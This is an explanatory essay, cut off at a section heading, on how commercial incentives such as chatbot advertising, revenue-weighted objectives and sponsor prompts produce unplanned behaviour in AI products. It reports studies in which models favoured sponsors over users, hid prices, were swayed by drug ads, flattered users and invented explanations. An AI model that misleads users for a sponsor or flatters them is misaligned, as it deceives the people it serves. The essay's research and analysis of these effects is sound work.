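# How commercial incentives produce unplanned behaviour in AI products

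## Commercial incentives, model objectives and unplanned behaviour

A chatbot such as ChatGPT or Claude is a commercial product built around a language model, a program that writes text one small piece at a time. The company behind it wants good answers and also revenue, from subscriptions, advertising or commissions on sales. A commercial incentive is anything that means the company earns more when the product behaves in a certain way. The model objective is narrower. It is whatever the model is rewarded for in training, usually answers that people or a grading model rate as helpful.

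A company's commercial incentives can influence its model's objectives even if the company keeps the two separate on paper. The company may never tell the model to sell anything, but still train it on customers' clicks or release whichever version keeps subscribers longest. If the model then does something profitable that nobody at the company specified or asked for, the behaviour is unplanned, even though the company's choices caused it.

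### How developers make a chatbot

The work starts with pretraining. The developer takes a neural network, a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers called weights, and a vast body of text, much of it from the web. Given a stretch of this text, the network assigns a probability to every possible next word or word fragment. The training program then adjusts the weights to raise the probability of the one that actually came next. After enough repetitions, the network can continue almost any text plausibly. It is not yet an assistant, because it may well follow a question with five more questions, as on an exam paper, instead of answering it.

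Commercial incentives have the least direct influence at this stage, though they are not absent. The web is full of marketing copy, and some firms now write with chatbots in mind. An AFP report published by The Straits Times in February 2026, *New world for users and brands as ads hit AI chatbots*, describes "generative engine optimisation", or shaping web pages so that chatbots mention a brand. GetMint, a French start-up, told AFP it had found 90 rules for such content and claimed 100 clients. Here the incentive is the brand's rather than the chatbot maker's, and outsiders can rarely tell whether a page influenced the chatbot through pretraining or because the chatbot found it in a web search.

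The next step is fine-tuning on examples. People write sample conversations, or a stronger model generates them, and the same prediction training continues on this much smaller set. The network learns the question-and-answer format, a tone, a typical length and habits such as ending with an offer to do more. Such an offer is good service, but it also prolongs the conversation, and it is impossible to tell from the examples alone which of these was the reason for including it.

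The third stage is reinforcement learning. The model produces answers, something scores them, and training makes higher-scoring answers more likely. The score is the reward signal. Often it comes from a second network, the reward model, which developers fit to human comparisons: a rater sees answers A and B and picks one. The reward model gives each answer a number r, chosen so that

P(rater prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

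Equal scores mean a 50% chance for each answer, and a lead of one point means about 73%. The developer then trains the chatbot to raise

average r − β × (distance from the fine-tuned model)

where β is a number that the developer picks to stop the model from drifting into strange text that happens to score well.

Neither formula includes truth or the user's long-term good. The number r is a proxy, a measurable stand-in for what the developer wants. If raters slightly prefer answers that agree with them, r will be slightly higher for those answers, and training will push the model to agree wherever that raises r. Developers can also combine several signals, such as automatic checks on computer code or thumbs-up clicks from live users. They could add a purchase or a renewed subscription as another term, which would make the commercial incentive part of the model objective.

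### From model to product

Training produces a large file of weights. Turning that file into a product people use every day takes further decisions, and commercial incentives can influence each of them.

The operator writes a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the model reads before the user's message. A shop that rents a model can use this prompt to favour its own brands. Many products also have a memory, which carries notes from one conversation to the next. Memory makes an assistant more useful and harder to leave, and it can also be used for advertising. According to OpenAI's help page *Ads in ChatGPT*, the company may draw on memories and past chats to choose an advertisement when a user has personalisation switched on. The model may also have tools, such as a search engine or a checkout. Whatever a tool returns becomes part of the model's input, and a seller may have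 paid to appear there.

The last decision is which version to release. Developers usually have several candidates and can compare them with an A/B test, which gives two versions to randomly chosen groups of users. The test may measure ratings, how many users keep their subscriptions, or engagement (how much and how often people use the product). A company that picks the version with more return visits selects for whatever brought people back, possibly without knowing what that was.

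### Two questions that separate design from accident

Commercially driven unplanned behaviour is behaviour that nobody specified and that would disappear if the company took the commercial incentive away.

Labelled advertisements exist to earn revenue, but they do not count as unplanned behaviour. OpenAI's *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT*, published in January 2026, specified that advertisements would appear at the bottom of answers, labelled and visibly separated from the answer.

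If managers secretly order a chatbot to put hotels that pay a commission at the top of its recommendations, the ranking is still planned, though users would have every reason to feel cheated. The New Republic's *AI Is Going to Revolutionize Advertising in the Worst Imaginable Way* quotes Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, on a similar concern. In 2024 he called the combination of advertising and AI "uniquely unsettling" and imagined having to work out who had paid to influence an answer. The distinction between secret and unplanned behaviour matters in practice because a secret order leaves evidence, such as an instruction, a line of code or a person who remembers the meeting, while unplanned behaviour may leave none.

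Flattery, which researchers call sycophancy, is the standard example of unplanned behaviour. A sycophantic model tells users what pleases them at the expense of what is true or good for them. It can learn to do this without anyone intending it, because users click approval more often when a model praises them and training rewards those clicks. In April 2025, OpenAI had to withdraw an update to GPT-4o after the model became flattering.

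The second question is harder to answer here than it looks, and the answer will often be a matter of degree. University volunteers also like praise, so a charity that trained a model on their ratings would probably get some flattery. But one can still ask whether the flattery shrinks, and by how much, when the developer removes the commercial part, such as the clicks of live customers.

Some unplanned behaviour has nothing to do with commercial incentives. *I Asked ChatGPT Where My Ads Were*, published by the trade publication AdExchanger, recounts how its reporter asked ChatGPT why no advertisements were showing. ChatGPT replied that they ran only on mobile devices and made a chart to go with the claim, which OpenAI told the publication was untrue. Language models invent explanations on all sorts of subjects, so there is no reason to think a company without advertisers would have avoided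 this error.

The answer to the first question can change over time. A company may discover that its model flatters users, see that subscriptions are holding up, and leave the model alone. The flattery was accidental at first, but it becomes a decision on the day the company finds out. The second question is hard to answer because nobody can rerun a company's history without its revenue. The nearest substitute is a paired test, which runs the same request with and without a commercial element, so that the tester can attribute any systematic difference to that element.

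### Advertising in chatbots in late 2026

Advertising is the most visible commercial incentive in chatbots, and it grew quickly in 2026. OpenAI began testing advertisements in the United States on 9 February, for logged-in adults on its Free plan and on Go, the $8-a-month tier. According to OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026), the company announced pilots in Canada, Australia and New Zealand in March, and by 11 August it had launched advertisements in the United Kingdom, Mexico, Brazil, Japan and South Korea. At the end of August, OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026) reported that advertising had reached an annualised revenue rate of $1 billion. By 21 October, ChatGPT had advertising in 89 countries, more than 100,000 advertisers to date and 1.2 billion weekly users, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries*. AdExchanger's *ChatGPT Ads Is Expanding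 To New Markets And Exploring New Ad Formats* cites an analyst's estimate that about 60,000 of those advertisers were active in early October.

ChatGPT usually shows a single advertisement below the answer. OpenAI is also testing a format with several images, which appears while ChatGPT generates a picture and disappears when the picture is done. OpenAI shows no advertisements to accounts it identifies as belonging to under-18s, and its policy excludes advertisements from conversations on sensitive topics such as personal health, mental health and politics. Free users can switch advertisements off if they accept fewer messages and features.

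OpenAI chooses which advertisement to show through what its guide for advertisers, *Ads in ChatGPT: The Basics*, calls a relevance-weighted, second-price auction. The guide does not give the formula, but in the textbook version the system multiplies each bid by a relevance score, and the winner pays only as much as it needed to win. For example, if one firm bids $4 per click with relevance 0.5, its score is 2.0. If another bids $3 with relevance 0.8, its score is 2.4, so it wins. It pays $2.50 per click, which is the losing score divided by its own relevance (2.0 / 0.8). Advertisers can pay per view or per click, and can ask the system to aim for conversions such as purchases. By August most campaigns used click-based or outcome-based bidding, so OpenAI's advertising income now depends largely on what users do after they see an advertisement.

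OpenAI says that advertising does not affect ChatGPT's answers. The advertising system is separate from the chat model, and by default the model cannot see the advertisement under its reply. SE Ranking, a firm that sells search-marketing tools, reports in *ChatGPT shows ads on 1 in 4 commercial queries* that in 96.37% of placements the answer did not cite the advertiser as a source. This is consistent with OpenAI's claim but is weak evidence for it, because it does not show how often answers would have cited the same firms if they had not bought advertisements. The same study found advertisements on 28.69% of its healthcare prompts. This seems to conflict with the health exclusion, though a commercial question about healthcare may not count as personal health under OpenAI's rules.

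Estimates of how many conversations carry an advertisement vary by source. Sostav, a Russian trade publication, relays figures from Similarweb and Adthena, two firms that track web traffic and search advertising, and warns against comparing them directly. Search Engine Land's *Study: ChatGPT ads appear on 26% of commercial prompts* gives SE Ranking's rate, which covers only prompts with a commercial purpose. Two marketing-technology firms, Evertune and cloro, counted individual responses. Evertune's results appear in *ChatGPT Shows an Ad in 1 in 8 Responses* (Robinson, 2026), and cloro's appear in its *ChatGPT Ads Penetration Study* (2026).

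| Measured by | What the firm counted | Period | Share with an advertisement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similarweb, via Sostav | Chats on US devices | June 2026 | 26% (14% in May) |
| Adthena, via Sostav | ChatGPT use in the US | 13–20 July 2026 | 24.7% |
| SE Ranking, via Search Engine Land | Over 50,000 commercial prompts | 2026 | 25.94% |
| Evertune, via Robinson | Over 400,000 responses | Published 15 June 2026 | About 13% |
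| cloro | US responses in its own monitoring set | Week to 3 July 2026 | 51.0% |

Three of the five figures are near a quarter, but they measure different things, so the agreement may be partly luck. The rate was also unstable. In cloro's data, it jumped from 0.42% to 26.5% in May and fell below 1% by mid-June before rising again. Exposure may also vary with income. Lurie, Encarnación, Friedler and Metaxa audited ChatGPT with 91 simulated accounts and found that lower-income users were more likely to see advertisements, according to Communicate's *ChatGPT's first Ads reveal who is seeing them*.

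Google has gone further towards putting advertisements inside the answer. *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention* (2026) documents that they can run above, below and, in some markets, within AI Overviews, the summaries at the top of Google's search results. Google began testing advertisements in AI Mode, its conversational search, in May 2025. In late October 2026 it announced an expansion to ten or so more countries, including India, Canada and Nigeria (Schwartz, 2026, *Google Expands Ads In AI Mode In More Countries*). According to Business Today's *Google's Search growth slips to 12%*, Google's chief business officer told investors that AI Mode had been earning less than ordinary search, and the company plans sponsored recommendations within AI-generated answers. In March, people who connected their personal apps to AI Mode saw no advertisements,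 but in October Google started testing them there too (Search Engine Roundtable, *Google Ads Coming To AI Mode With Personal Intelligence*).

AFP reported that Microsoft has run advertisements in its Copilot assistant since 2023 and that the search company Perplexity began testing them in 2024. Chris Ungureanu writes on his personal website that Meta shows no advertisements in its chatbot but has used people's chats since December 2025 to target advertisements on Facebook and Instagram. Anthropic, which makes Claude, has promised to carry no advertisements. *Anthropic is going after ChatGPT in a buzzy new ad campaign* (Carroll, 2026) compares this promise with OpenAI's advertising plans.

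### Four routes from revenue to behaviour

If the separation between the advertising system and the chat model holds, it blocks the most direct way for an advertiser to influence the model's answers, but other ways remain.

A commercial interest can enter a model's input through a system prompt, a search result or a sponsored passage, and the model may then do more with it than anyone asked. Even in ChatGPT, a user can press a button to share an advertisement with the model and ask about it.

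Commercial incentives can also affect a model's behaviour through training. If clicks, approval or sales feed into the reward signal, the model can learn habits that raise those numbers, and the habits persist in conversations that contain no advertisements.

Choosing between versions of a model can have a similar effect, even when training includes no commercial signal. OpenAI's stated principle is not to optimise for time spent in ChatGPT, but it still has an incentive to do so. According to Similarweb, 66.3% of ChatGPT's advertisements appear after the user's second request or later, so a version that keeps people talking would offer more places to put them.

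A product can raise a metric by giving its users better answers or by changing the users themselves, so that they rely on it more, want different things or become easier to predict.

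## Why a small weight on revenue can change many answers

Even a slight influence from revenue, however it gets into a chatbot, can change many of the chatbot's answers, though it usually has little effect on their average quality. A little algebra shows why.

### A worked example

Suppose a system has several possible answers to a question and picks the one with the highest value of

H + λR

where H is the helpfulness of the answer, R is the revenue it brings in and λ (the Greek letter lambda) is the weight on revenue. If λ is 0, only helpfulness counts. If λ is 0.05, the system will give up as much as 0.05 of helpfulness for one unit of revenue.

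In a made-up example, a user asks for a hotel. A plain answer has H = 0.80 and R = 0, and a sponsored answer has H = 0.79 and R = 1. Their totals are 0.80 and 0.79 + λ, so the sponsored answer scores higher when λ exceeds 0.01. The user would then get a slightly less helpful answer, by 0.01, and would probably never know.

Suppose the plain answer is always at least as helpful as the sponsored one, and the gap between them is spread evenly from 0 to 0.5 across many such questions. At λ = 0.05, the system picks the sponsored answer whenever the gap is below 0.05. That is a tenth of the range, so 10% of the answers change. The gap on those questions averages 0.025, so mean helpfulness over all questions falls by 10% × 0.025 = 0.0025.

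| λ | Answers changed | Fall in mean helpfulness | Average loss per changed answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 2% | 0.0001 | 0.005 |
| 0.05 | 10% | 0.0025 | 0.025 |
| 0.10 | 20% | 0.01 | 0.05 |
| 0.25 | 50% | 0.0625 | 0.125 |

Doubling λ doubles the number of changed answers but quadruples the loss. The same pattern holds for other spreads of gaps, as long as λ is small. Let f(g) be the density of gaps of size g, meaning how common they are. Then

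share of answers changed = ∫₀^λ f(g) dg ≈ f(0) × λ

fall in mean helpfulness = ∫₀^λ g f(g) dg ≈ f(0) × λ² / 2

In the example, f is 2 throughout, which gives 2λ and λ². The square appears because raising λ flips more questions, and the added flips do more harm.

Something similar happens when a system adjusts an answer gradually, for instance by giving a sponsor's product more prominence. Suppose that extra prominence x reduces helpfulness by kx²/2 and raises revenue by rx, and that the system gives revenue a weight of λ. The system then chooses x = λr/k, which is proportional to λ, and helpfulness falls by λ²r²/(2k), which is proportional to λ². The loss is small when λ is small because helpfulness peaks at x = 0, where small changes in x barely affect it.

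Akerlof and Yellen used this pattern in a model of business cycles. Firms that are slow to adjust prices and wages lose an amount that depends on the square of a shock, while the effect on the economy is proportional to the shock. When the shock is small, each firm therefore has little reason to correct a mistake that matters a good deal in aggregate.

A company that releases a slightly worse version of its product because that version earns more has acted as if it had a λ, even if no engineer wrote λ into a program and nobody there could say what the number was.

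### What an average score can miss

Suppose a developer scores separate samples of answers from a version with λ = 0 and a version with λ = 0.05, and the scores vary from question to question with a standard deviation of 0.2. At 5% significance and with an 80% chance of detection, the developer would need about 100,000 scored answers from each version to detect a fall of 0.0025 in the average score, but only about 75 from each to detect a rise in sponsored answers from none to 10%. Putting the same questions to both versions removes much of the noise in the scores, but it does not help if the graders cannot tell 0.79 from 0.80.

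A small weight on revenue changes many answers only if many plain and sponsored answers are nearly tied. If every plain answer beat its sponsored alternative by at least 0.1, a λ of 0.05 would change nothing. If half of all questions were exact ties, any positive λ would switch that half to the sponsored answer without reducing helpfulness. Questions about hotels and headphones probably produce many near-ties, and arithmetic questions very few. The drug-advertisement study in the next section involves near-equal options in medicine.

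Raising λ from 0.05 to 0.10 adds another 0.0075 to the loss, three times as much as the step from 0 to 0.05. The calculation also assumes that the system was picking the most helpful answer before revenue was considered. Chatbots usually choose their words with some randomness, so they are never exactly at maximum helpfulness, and part of the loss may then grow in proportion to λ. An answer changes when the gap in helpfulness is smaller than λR, so a sponsor that pays a much higher commission than the others can win even where its product is clearly worse.

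The most serious weakness is that H may leave out a fixed harm from each changed answer, perhaps because the user took the advice to be independent. If so, the total harm grows with the number of changed answers, and the reassuring squared relationship no longer holds.

### Goodhart's law

In the example, the company can measure helpfulness directly, but in practice it has only a proxy, such as thumbs-up clicks. In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart, writing about monetary policy, observed that statistical regularities tend to break down when governments use them for control. The popular version of Goodhart's law is "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure".

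Thumbs-up clicks may correlate with good answers as long as nobody optimises for clicks. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) makes the general point that a proxy M can correlate positively with the real target V even if the policy with the highest expected M does not have the highest expected V. The correlation describes the answers a system used to give, but maximising M leads to different answers, including some that were once too rare to affect the correlation.

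How bad this gets depends on the errors in the proxy. Suppose a score is true quality plus an independent error, and both follow bell curves of the same width. An answer that scores 2 points above average can then be expected to be only 1 point better than average. Choosing by score still helps, but half of the apparent gain is error. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) describes worse cases, in which extreme errors are more common than extreme quality. In a "weak" case, the correlation between score and quality among the top-scoring options shrinks towards zero, and further optimisation achieves nothing. In a "strong" case, the correlation turns negative, so pushing the score higher makes the real outcome worse.

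Goodhart's law is a warning, but its popular wording is too absolute. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* points out that not all proxies become harmful and that stronger optimisation does not always hurt. The developer has to check the proxy under the optimisation pressure it will face.

### Paying for the measurable task

Economists have studied a related problem in how human workers are paid. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) models an employer who wants several things from a worker but can measure only some of them. One example is paying teachers by their pupils' test scores. Critics of such schemes argue that teachers would neglect curiosity and creative thinking to teach what the tests cover.

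In the two-task version, the worker divides effort between a measured task (1) and an unmeasured task (2). The employer pays a fixed wage plus an amount α for each unit of measured performance. The worker then chooses the mix of effort that gives the best return after allowing for the cost of the effort and the risk of uncertain pay. For the employer, the best α is

B₁ − B₂ × (C₁₂ / C₂₂)

divided by a positive term that allows for risk. B₁ and B₂ are the values to the employer of a little more effort on each task. C₁₂ measures how much effort on one task raises the cost of more effort on the other, and C₂₂ measures how fast the cost of the unmeasured task climbs as the worker does more of it.

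The employer should pay less for measured performance if the tasks compete for the same hours (C₁₂ is positive), and more if working on one makes the other easier (C₁₂ is negative). The best α can even be zero, as Holmstrom and Milgrom prove for a building contractor whose punctuality the homeowner can measure, but not his courtesy, attention to detail or "helpful advice". They assume that the job is worthless without those unmeasured qualities, that the contractor can move effort freely between tasks and that he will do some work without a bonus. Any bonus for punctuality then draws all his effort away from the rest, so a fixed wage is best.

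A language model does not get tired, so its "effort" is only an analogy. But answers have limited room, users have limited attention and developers have limited time for training, and revenue can compete with helpfulness for all of these. Pursuing revenue can also support helpfulness, since a model that understands a request better will probably be better at answering it and finding a product the user wants. We cannot tell from the 1991 model which effect is larger in a chatbot.

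The analogy is much closer for a company's own staff. Kohavi, Deng and colleagues (2012) report in *Trustworthy Online Controlled Experiments* that executives had two top long-term goals for Bing, Microsoft's search engine: its share of queries and its revenue per search. Many project teams had incentives to raise those two numbers. Such a team can neglect answer quality without anyone deciding that it matters less.

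Holmstrom and Milgrom's other remedy is to give the easily measured tasks to one person and the rest to another. OpenAI says it keeps its advertising system separate from its chat model, which is a similar division. It would work for the same reason, as long as nobody judges the chat model by advertising revenue.

### Optimising an incomplete list

A company could respond by measuring more things. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) examines what happens if it still leaves some out. In the paper's model, people value L attributes of the world, but an AI system's objective includes only J of them, where J is less than L. More of any attribute is better, but resources are limited, so beyond some point increasing one means reducing another.

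One example is a recommender system, software that ranks posts or videos. People value four attributes: advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and the well-being of the community. Total utility is the sum of the four, and the sum of their squares cannot exceed 100. The designers include only revenue and engagement quality in the objective, because diversity is costly to measure and well-being is extremely hard to measure.

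Utility rises at first and then falls. The best possible total is 20, with each of the four attributes at 5. If the system maximises its own two attributes, each reaches about 7.07 and nothing is left for diversity and well-being, so the total is about 14.1. A company that checked early would have seen a real improvement and might well have decided to continue.

They prove that if the optimisation converges, every attribute missing from the objective ends at its lowest possible level. This is because, if a missing attribute were above its minimum, the system could still improve its score by lowering that attribute slightly and using the freed resources to raise one that the objective includes.

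That need not be a disaster, since the lowest level of something may be tolerable. The main theorem gives the conditions under which it becomes one. Pick any level of utility, however low. The result is that optimising any incomplete objective of this type will eventually bring utility down to that level or below, if two things hold:

- Pushing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or undesirable. In mathematical terms, the set of feasible states with at least a given utility is compact, whatever utility one chooses.
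- At least one missing attribute can fall low enough. How low depends on the level of utility in question.

The theorem also assumes that the objective stays fixed and that optimisation continues until the score reaches its maximum or grows without limit. Real training stops earlier, a penalty usually keeps the model near its starting point, and developers change their metrics when they see something going wrong. So although the theorem gives a reason to distrust the argument that a metric is safe because it has worked so far, it does not imply that a chatbot with a revenue target will become arbitrarily harmful.

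Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also prove that some precautions work within the model. If the system leaves the missing attributes unchanged, utility can only improve, but this is hard to arrange when nobody has a full list of those attributes. Utility also improves if people keep updating the objective to cover what currently matters most, as long as the system wastes nothing and changes the world slowly enough for them to keep up. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) reaches a compatible result in a different model. A sufficiently capable system that maximises an imperfect proxy causes catastrophe unless the proxy contains an astronomical amount of information about the true goal, but when capability is limited, some imperfect proxies still improve on the present.

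Revenue adds a lasting reason to push answers in one direction. Without it, the objective would still be incomplete, because a helpfulness score also leaves things out.

### Do the aims converge in the long run?

One could object that revenue depends on satisfied users. A chatbot that gives bad advice will lose them, so a company that looks far enough ahead should want roughly what its users want.

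The best evidence for this comes from Google. *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads* (Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang, 2015) describes tests that showed groups of users different search ads, usually for about three months. Afterwards all the groups saw the same ads, so any remaining difference in clicks had to come from what users had learned. Users became less willing to click after seeing poor ads and more willing after seeing good ones. Google cut the number of ads on its mobile search pages by about 50% over two years and found that this benefited both users and the business. *Focus on the Long-Term*, the accompanying conference paper by Hohnhold and O'Brien (2015), suggests that other websites could show fewer ads at no long-term cost.

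All of them worked for Google, and neither account gives the revenue figures, but the finding is credible partly because it went against the easy assumption that more advertisements mean more money. The aims do not always conflict, even in the short run. Kohavi, in a later book also called *Trustworthy Online Controlled Experiments*, describes a new layout for advertisement titles that raised Bing's revenue by 12%, worth over $100 million a year in the United States, without significantly hurting the main measures of user experience. This may have been pure gain, but the λ² result is a reason for some caution, since such measures are likely to miss a small loss of quality.

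The argument for convergence holds only if the company measures for long enough. Kohavi and colleagues describe a Bing experiment in which a bug produced very poor search results. Queries per user rose by over 10% and revenue per user by over 30%, because people had to search again to find what they wanted and the advertisements looked better beside the bad results. Kohavi and colleagues concluded that queries and revenue were unreliable measures on their own and recommended sessions per user, because satisfied users return more often.

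Ryan Moulton, an engineer who has worked on Google's rankings for over 18 years, has disputed court accounts of the effect of worse search results. According to Search Engine Roundtable, he wrote that people attempt fewer tasks when results are worse. This fits the Bing figures, because people can need more searches for each task while gradually bringing fewer tasks. The extra searches appear at once, but the lost visits may take months to show. Collis makes a similar point in *The Consumer Welfare Effects of Online Ads*, that research on Facebook advertising needs a long period because users are slow to adjust. A chatbot maker that replaces its model every few months may never run a test long enough to detect the lost visits.

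Users also have to notice that quality has fallen. People often ask a chatbot which pension or medicine to choose because they cannot judge the answer themselves, whereas they find out quickly if they click on a bad advertisement. At λ = 0.05 in the worked example, changed answers are on average only 0.025 less helpful, and few users would leave over that. Their dissatisfaction therefore restrains the company least when two answers are almost equally helpful, which is when a small weight on revenue changes the choice between them.

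An answer is even harder to judge when readers cannot tell which parts are paid for. The ADM+S Centre's *A US judge just called Google the ‘highest quality search engine’* (2024) compares Google's results for "hotel" over the years. In 2013 the advertisements had a coloured box and a separate column. By 2016 the column had gone and the advertisements at the top looked more like ordinary results, and by 2024 sponsored links took up much of the screen. The comparison covers only one query, so it cannot show how Google's advertising changed overall.

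Finally, dissatisfied users have to be able to leave easily. In its antitrust case against Google, the U.S. Department of Justice (2023) argued that default settings strongly influence where people search, and cited Google's own estimate that it would lose significant revenue if it were no longer the default in Apple's Safari browser. This is one side's argument in a lawsuit, and it concerns search engines, but a chatbot that has stored years of a user's notes could be harder to leave. Some products may also keep users by making them more dependent, which a later section discusses.

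Switching costs affect how much a company can gain from showing more sponsored answers. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a user brings in $10 a month and has a 5% chance of leaving each month. That user is worth $200 on average. If more sponsored answers bring in another $1 a month, the company earns more overall as long as the monthly chance of leaving stays below 5.5%. A noticeable fall in quality could easily push it past that point when leaving is simple, but if users would lose years of saved conversations, the company can keep the extra dollar even if many of them are less satisfied.

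## Advertisements and sponsor instructions in the model's input

An operator can let revenue influence a chatbot's answers without training the model. One sentence about sponsors in the system prompt may be enough. In experiments with drug advertisements, a model changed its recommendations without being told to.

### How added text changes an answer

A model's weights stay fixed while people use it, but the probability it gives to each possible next word depends on all the text in its input, including the part of the answer it has already written. Adding a paragraph about a painkiller to the input changes these probabilities, including the probability that the answer will name that painkiller. Removing the paragraph restores the earlier probabilities, because the weights have not changed.

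Training probably makes models sensitive to advertisements and sponsor instructions in two ways. In pretraining, a model learns that whatever a document has already mentioned is likely to come up again. In later stages, it learns to follow instructions, especially those in the system prompt. An advertisement can influence the model through the first tendency alone, while a request to favour sponsors also relies on the second.

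Commercial text has more effect when the alternatives were already close. Suppose a model is choosing between a sponsored product and one rival, and the sponsored product's chance of being chosen depends on its lead in points, by the same formula as in a reward model. If the commercial text adds one point to that lead, a 50% chance rises to 73% and a 20% chance rises to 40%, but a 1% chance rises to only 2.7%. The pattern is similar in the H + λR calculation. The number of points added surely varies from question to question, so these figures are only a rough guide.

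Commercial text also differs in how much it leaves the model to decide. An explicit order to persuade specifies the goal. A soft instruction indicates that the company would like sponsors to do well, but does not specify what the model should do when that is bad for the user. An advertisement on its own contains no instruction, so any effect comes from exposure alone. Researchers tested all three in 2026.

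### A soft instruction to favour sponsors

Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Ads in AI Chatbots?*, tested 23 models in seven scenarios that set the company's interest against the user's, with 100 trials per condition. They drew on linguistics and advertising regulation to classify the ways a model might favour the company.

In the flight-booking scenario, the system prompt contains a soft cue about sponsorship, and the model must recommend either the sponsored flight or an alternative that costs little more than half as much. Another model, GPT-4o, then reads the answer and labels what the first model did. Other scenarios test whether a model interrupts a purchase to mention a sponsored product, leaves out prices when a comparison would be unfavourable, conceals the sponsorship or recommends harmful loans.

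Most of the models put the company's interest ahead of the user's in many of these situations. Grok 4.1 Fast, made by xAI, recommended the expensive sponsored option in 83% of trials. OpenAI's GPT 5.1 brought up sponsored options during a purchase in 94%, and Alibaba's Qwen 3 Next hid prices in 24%.

These rates come from the abstract of the first version, dated April 2026. Elsewhere the same version gives 88% for GPT 5.1 and 29% for Qwen 3 Next. With 100 trials, sampling error alone gives a measured rate of 83% a margin of about seven points either way, so the pattern is more reliable than any ranking of models that are five points apart.

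Leaving out the price, at 24%, is arguably more worrying than showing an unwanted sponsored alternative, at 94%. Users can ignore the alternative and carry on with the purchase, but if they never see the price, they lack the information they need to object.

The flight result is also hard to explain as a near-tie. If two flights differ only in price, the cheaper one is plainly better for the user, and a small weight on revenue would not normally overcome a gap that wide. Evidently, a mildly worded instruction can affect the model's choice as much as a heavy weight on revenue would.

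Wu and colleagues found that behaviour also varied strongly with the level of reasoning, meaning how much working a model writes out before it answers, and with the user's socio-economic status, as far as the model could infer it. More reasoning does not necessarily favour the user, since a model could use it to detect that a flight costs double or to find a better way to promote the flight. For Google's Gemini 3 Pro, the first version of the paper gives the gap between richer and poorer users as 47 percentage points in one place and 57 in another.

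Either figure is large enough to matter for testing. A company that tests its sponsor instruction on only one type of customer may get a rate that is badly wrong for another, and an average over all customers would hide the difference.

In *Just Ask for a Table*, Maier, Sopa and colleagues (2026) repeated the evaluation about a month later. They kept GPT-4o as the judge so their rates would be comparable with the earlier ones. They tested ten open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, along with GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o, the only two of the original 23 models they could still reach. Losing access to the others is a practical problem for this research, because a result about a commercial model can become impossible to check within weeks.

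Maier and colleagues also found that a user request of thirty tokens (words or parts of words), asking for a table, defeated the sponsored recommendations in all twelve models. This probably works because the model has to write the two prices side by side, and then produces its recommendation from text that includes them. A missing price would also leave an obvious gap in the table. The request is easy to make, but it only helps users who already suspect that a sponsor may be influencing the recommendations.

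### An advertisement with no instruction

Researchers at the Icahn School of Medicine at Mount Sinai in New York tested drug advertisements without a sponsor instruction, in a study published in *The Lancet Digital Health* in November 2026. *AI chatbot treatment recommendations are swayed by drug ads* (Shryock, 2026) reports that the researchers gave 12 models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic clinical cases written by physicians. The models read the cases either alone or immediately after a real, clearly labelled drug advertisement. The patient's details and the treatment choices were the same in both conditions.

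The four experiments covered 33 cases and produced 258,559 responses. In the main comparison, the models had to recommend one of four named drugs. Adding an advertisement for one of the drugs raised the share of responses recommending it from 35% to 47.6%. The advertisement contained information about the drug but no instruction to recommend it, according to the Russian edition of the business magazine Inc.

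That is about 126 extra recommendations per 1,000 responses, and the odds of choosing the advertised drug rose by a factor of about 1.7. The advertised drugs were already fairly popular choices before the advertisements appeared, since a model picking among four drugs at random would choose each 25% of the time.

Advertising did not clearly increase the models' recommendations of unsupported supplements or clearly inferior drugs. The shift in recommendations often occurred among treatments that were all clinically appropriate, and Mahmud Omar, the study's first author, said he was surprised by "how reasonable the answers often appeared".

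This resistance is reassuring, but the models may not have ignored those advertisements. If an advertisement multiplies the odds by 1.7 and the model would have chosen an inferior drug 1% of the time, the new rate is only about 1.7%, which a study could easily miss. Advertisements may have the same influence when one drug is clearly inferior as when the options are close, but a visible effect only when they are close. If so, a more persuasive advertisement, or several in a row, might have a larger effect than this experiment suggests.

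In four combinations of a model and a case, the advertised drug went from 0% of responses to 100%. Either a large or a small influence could produce such a reversal. If a model slightly prefers drug A and almost always gives its top choice, a modest push towards drug B can switch it from recommending A every time to recommending B every time. Complete reversals were rare, since 12 models and 33 cases allow up to 396 combinations.

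Patients would have had trouble spotting the influence. The models mentioned the advertisement in only 29.9% of a subset of free-text responses. HealthDay's *Advertising Influences Large Language Models' Drug Choices* (2026) adds that responses in which the model chose the advertised drug included 52.7% of the advertisement's claims, compared with 19.4% in other responses. Part of that difference would exist anyway, because an answer that recommends a drug normally lists its benefits, some of which will also be in the advertisement. Still, the figures show that a model can reuse an advertiser's material without the reader knowing where it came from.

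The effect of the advertisements varied widely between developers' models. ConsumerAffairs' *Drug ads can influence AI treatment recommendations, study finds* reports that, in an earlier public version of the research, Google's models shifted most towards the advertised drugs, followed by OpenAI's, while Anthropic's changed comparatively little. Inc. Russia gives the increases from that version as 29.8 percentage points for Google, 10.9 for OpenAI and about two for Anthropic. The published figures could differ, and all of them apply only to the models and conditions in the study. Still, the wide spread suggests that developers can reduce sensitivity to advertisements, though it doesn't show whether Anthropic did so on purpose.

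Running a case with and without the advertisement cannot show whether the model is influenced by the commercial message or by any favourable description of the drug. A textbook paragraph might influence it just as much. Separating these explanations would require a third version with the same facts in a neutral source. The distinction may matter little to a patient, since the advertisement is there only because a company paid for it. It matters more to a developer, because training a model to discount advertisements would not help if any favourable mention had the same effect.

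The Mount Sinai researchers did not study prescriptions, patients' decisions, costs or health outcomes. Two appropriate drugs can differ widely in price, so a recommendation can pass every clinical check and still be expensive for the patient or an insurer. A hospital that tests a model only against clinical guidelines would probably not notice a shift from one appropriate drug to another. The researchers recommend paired tests to catch such shifts.

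### An explicit order to persuade

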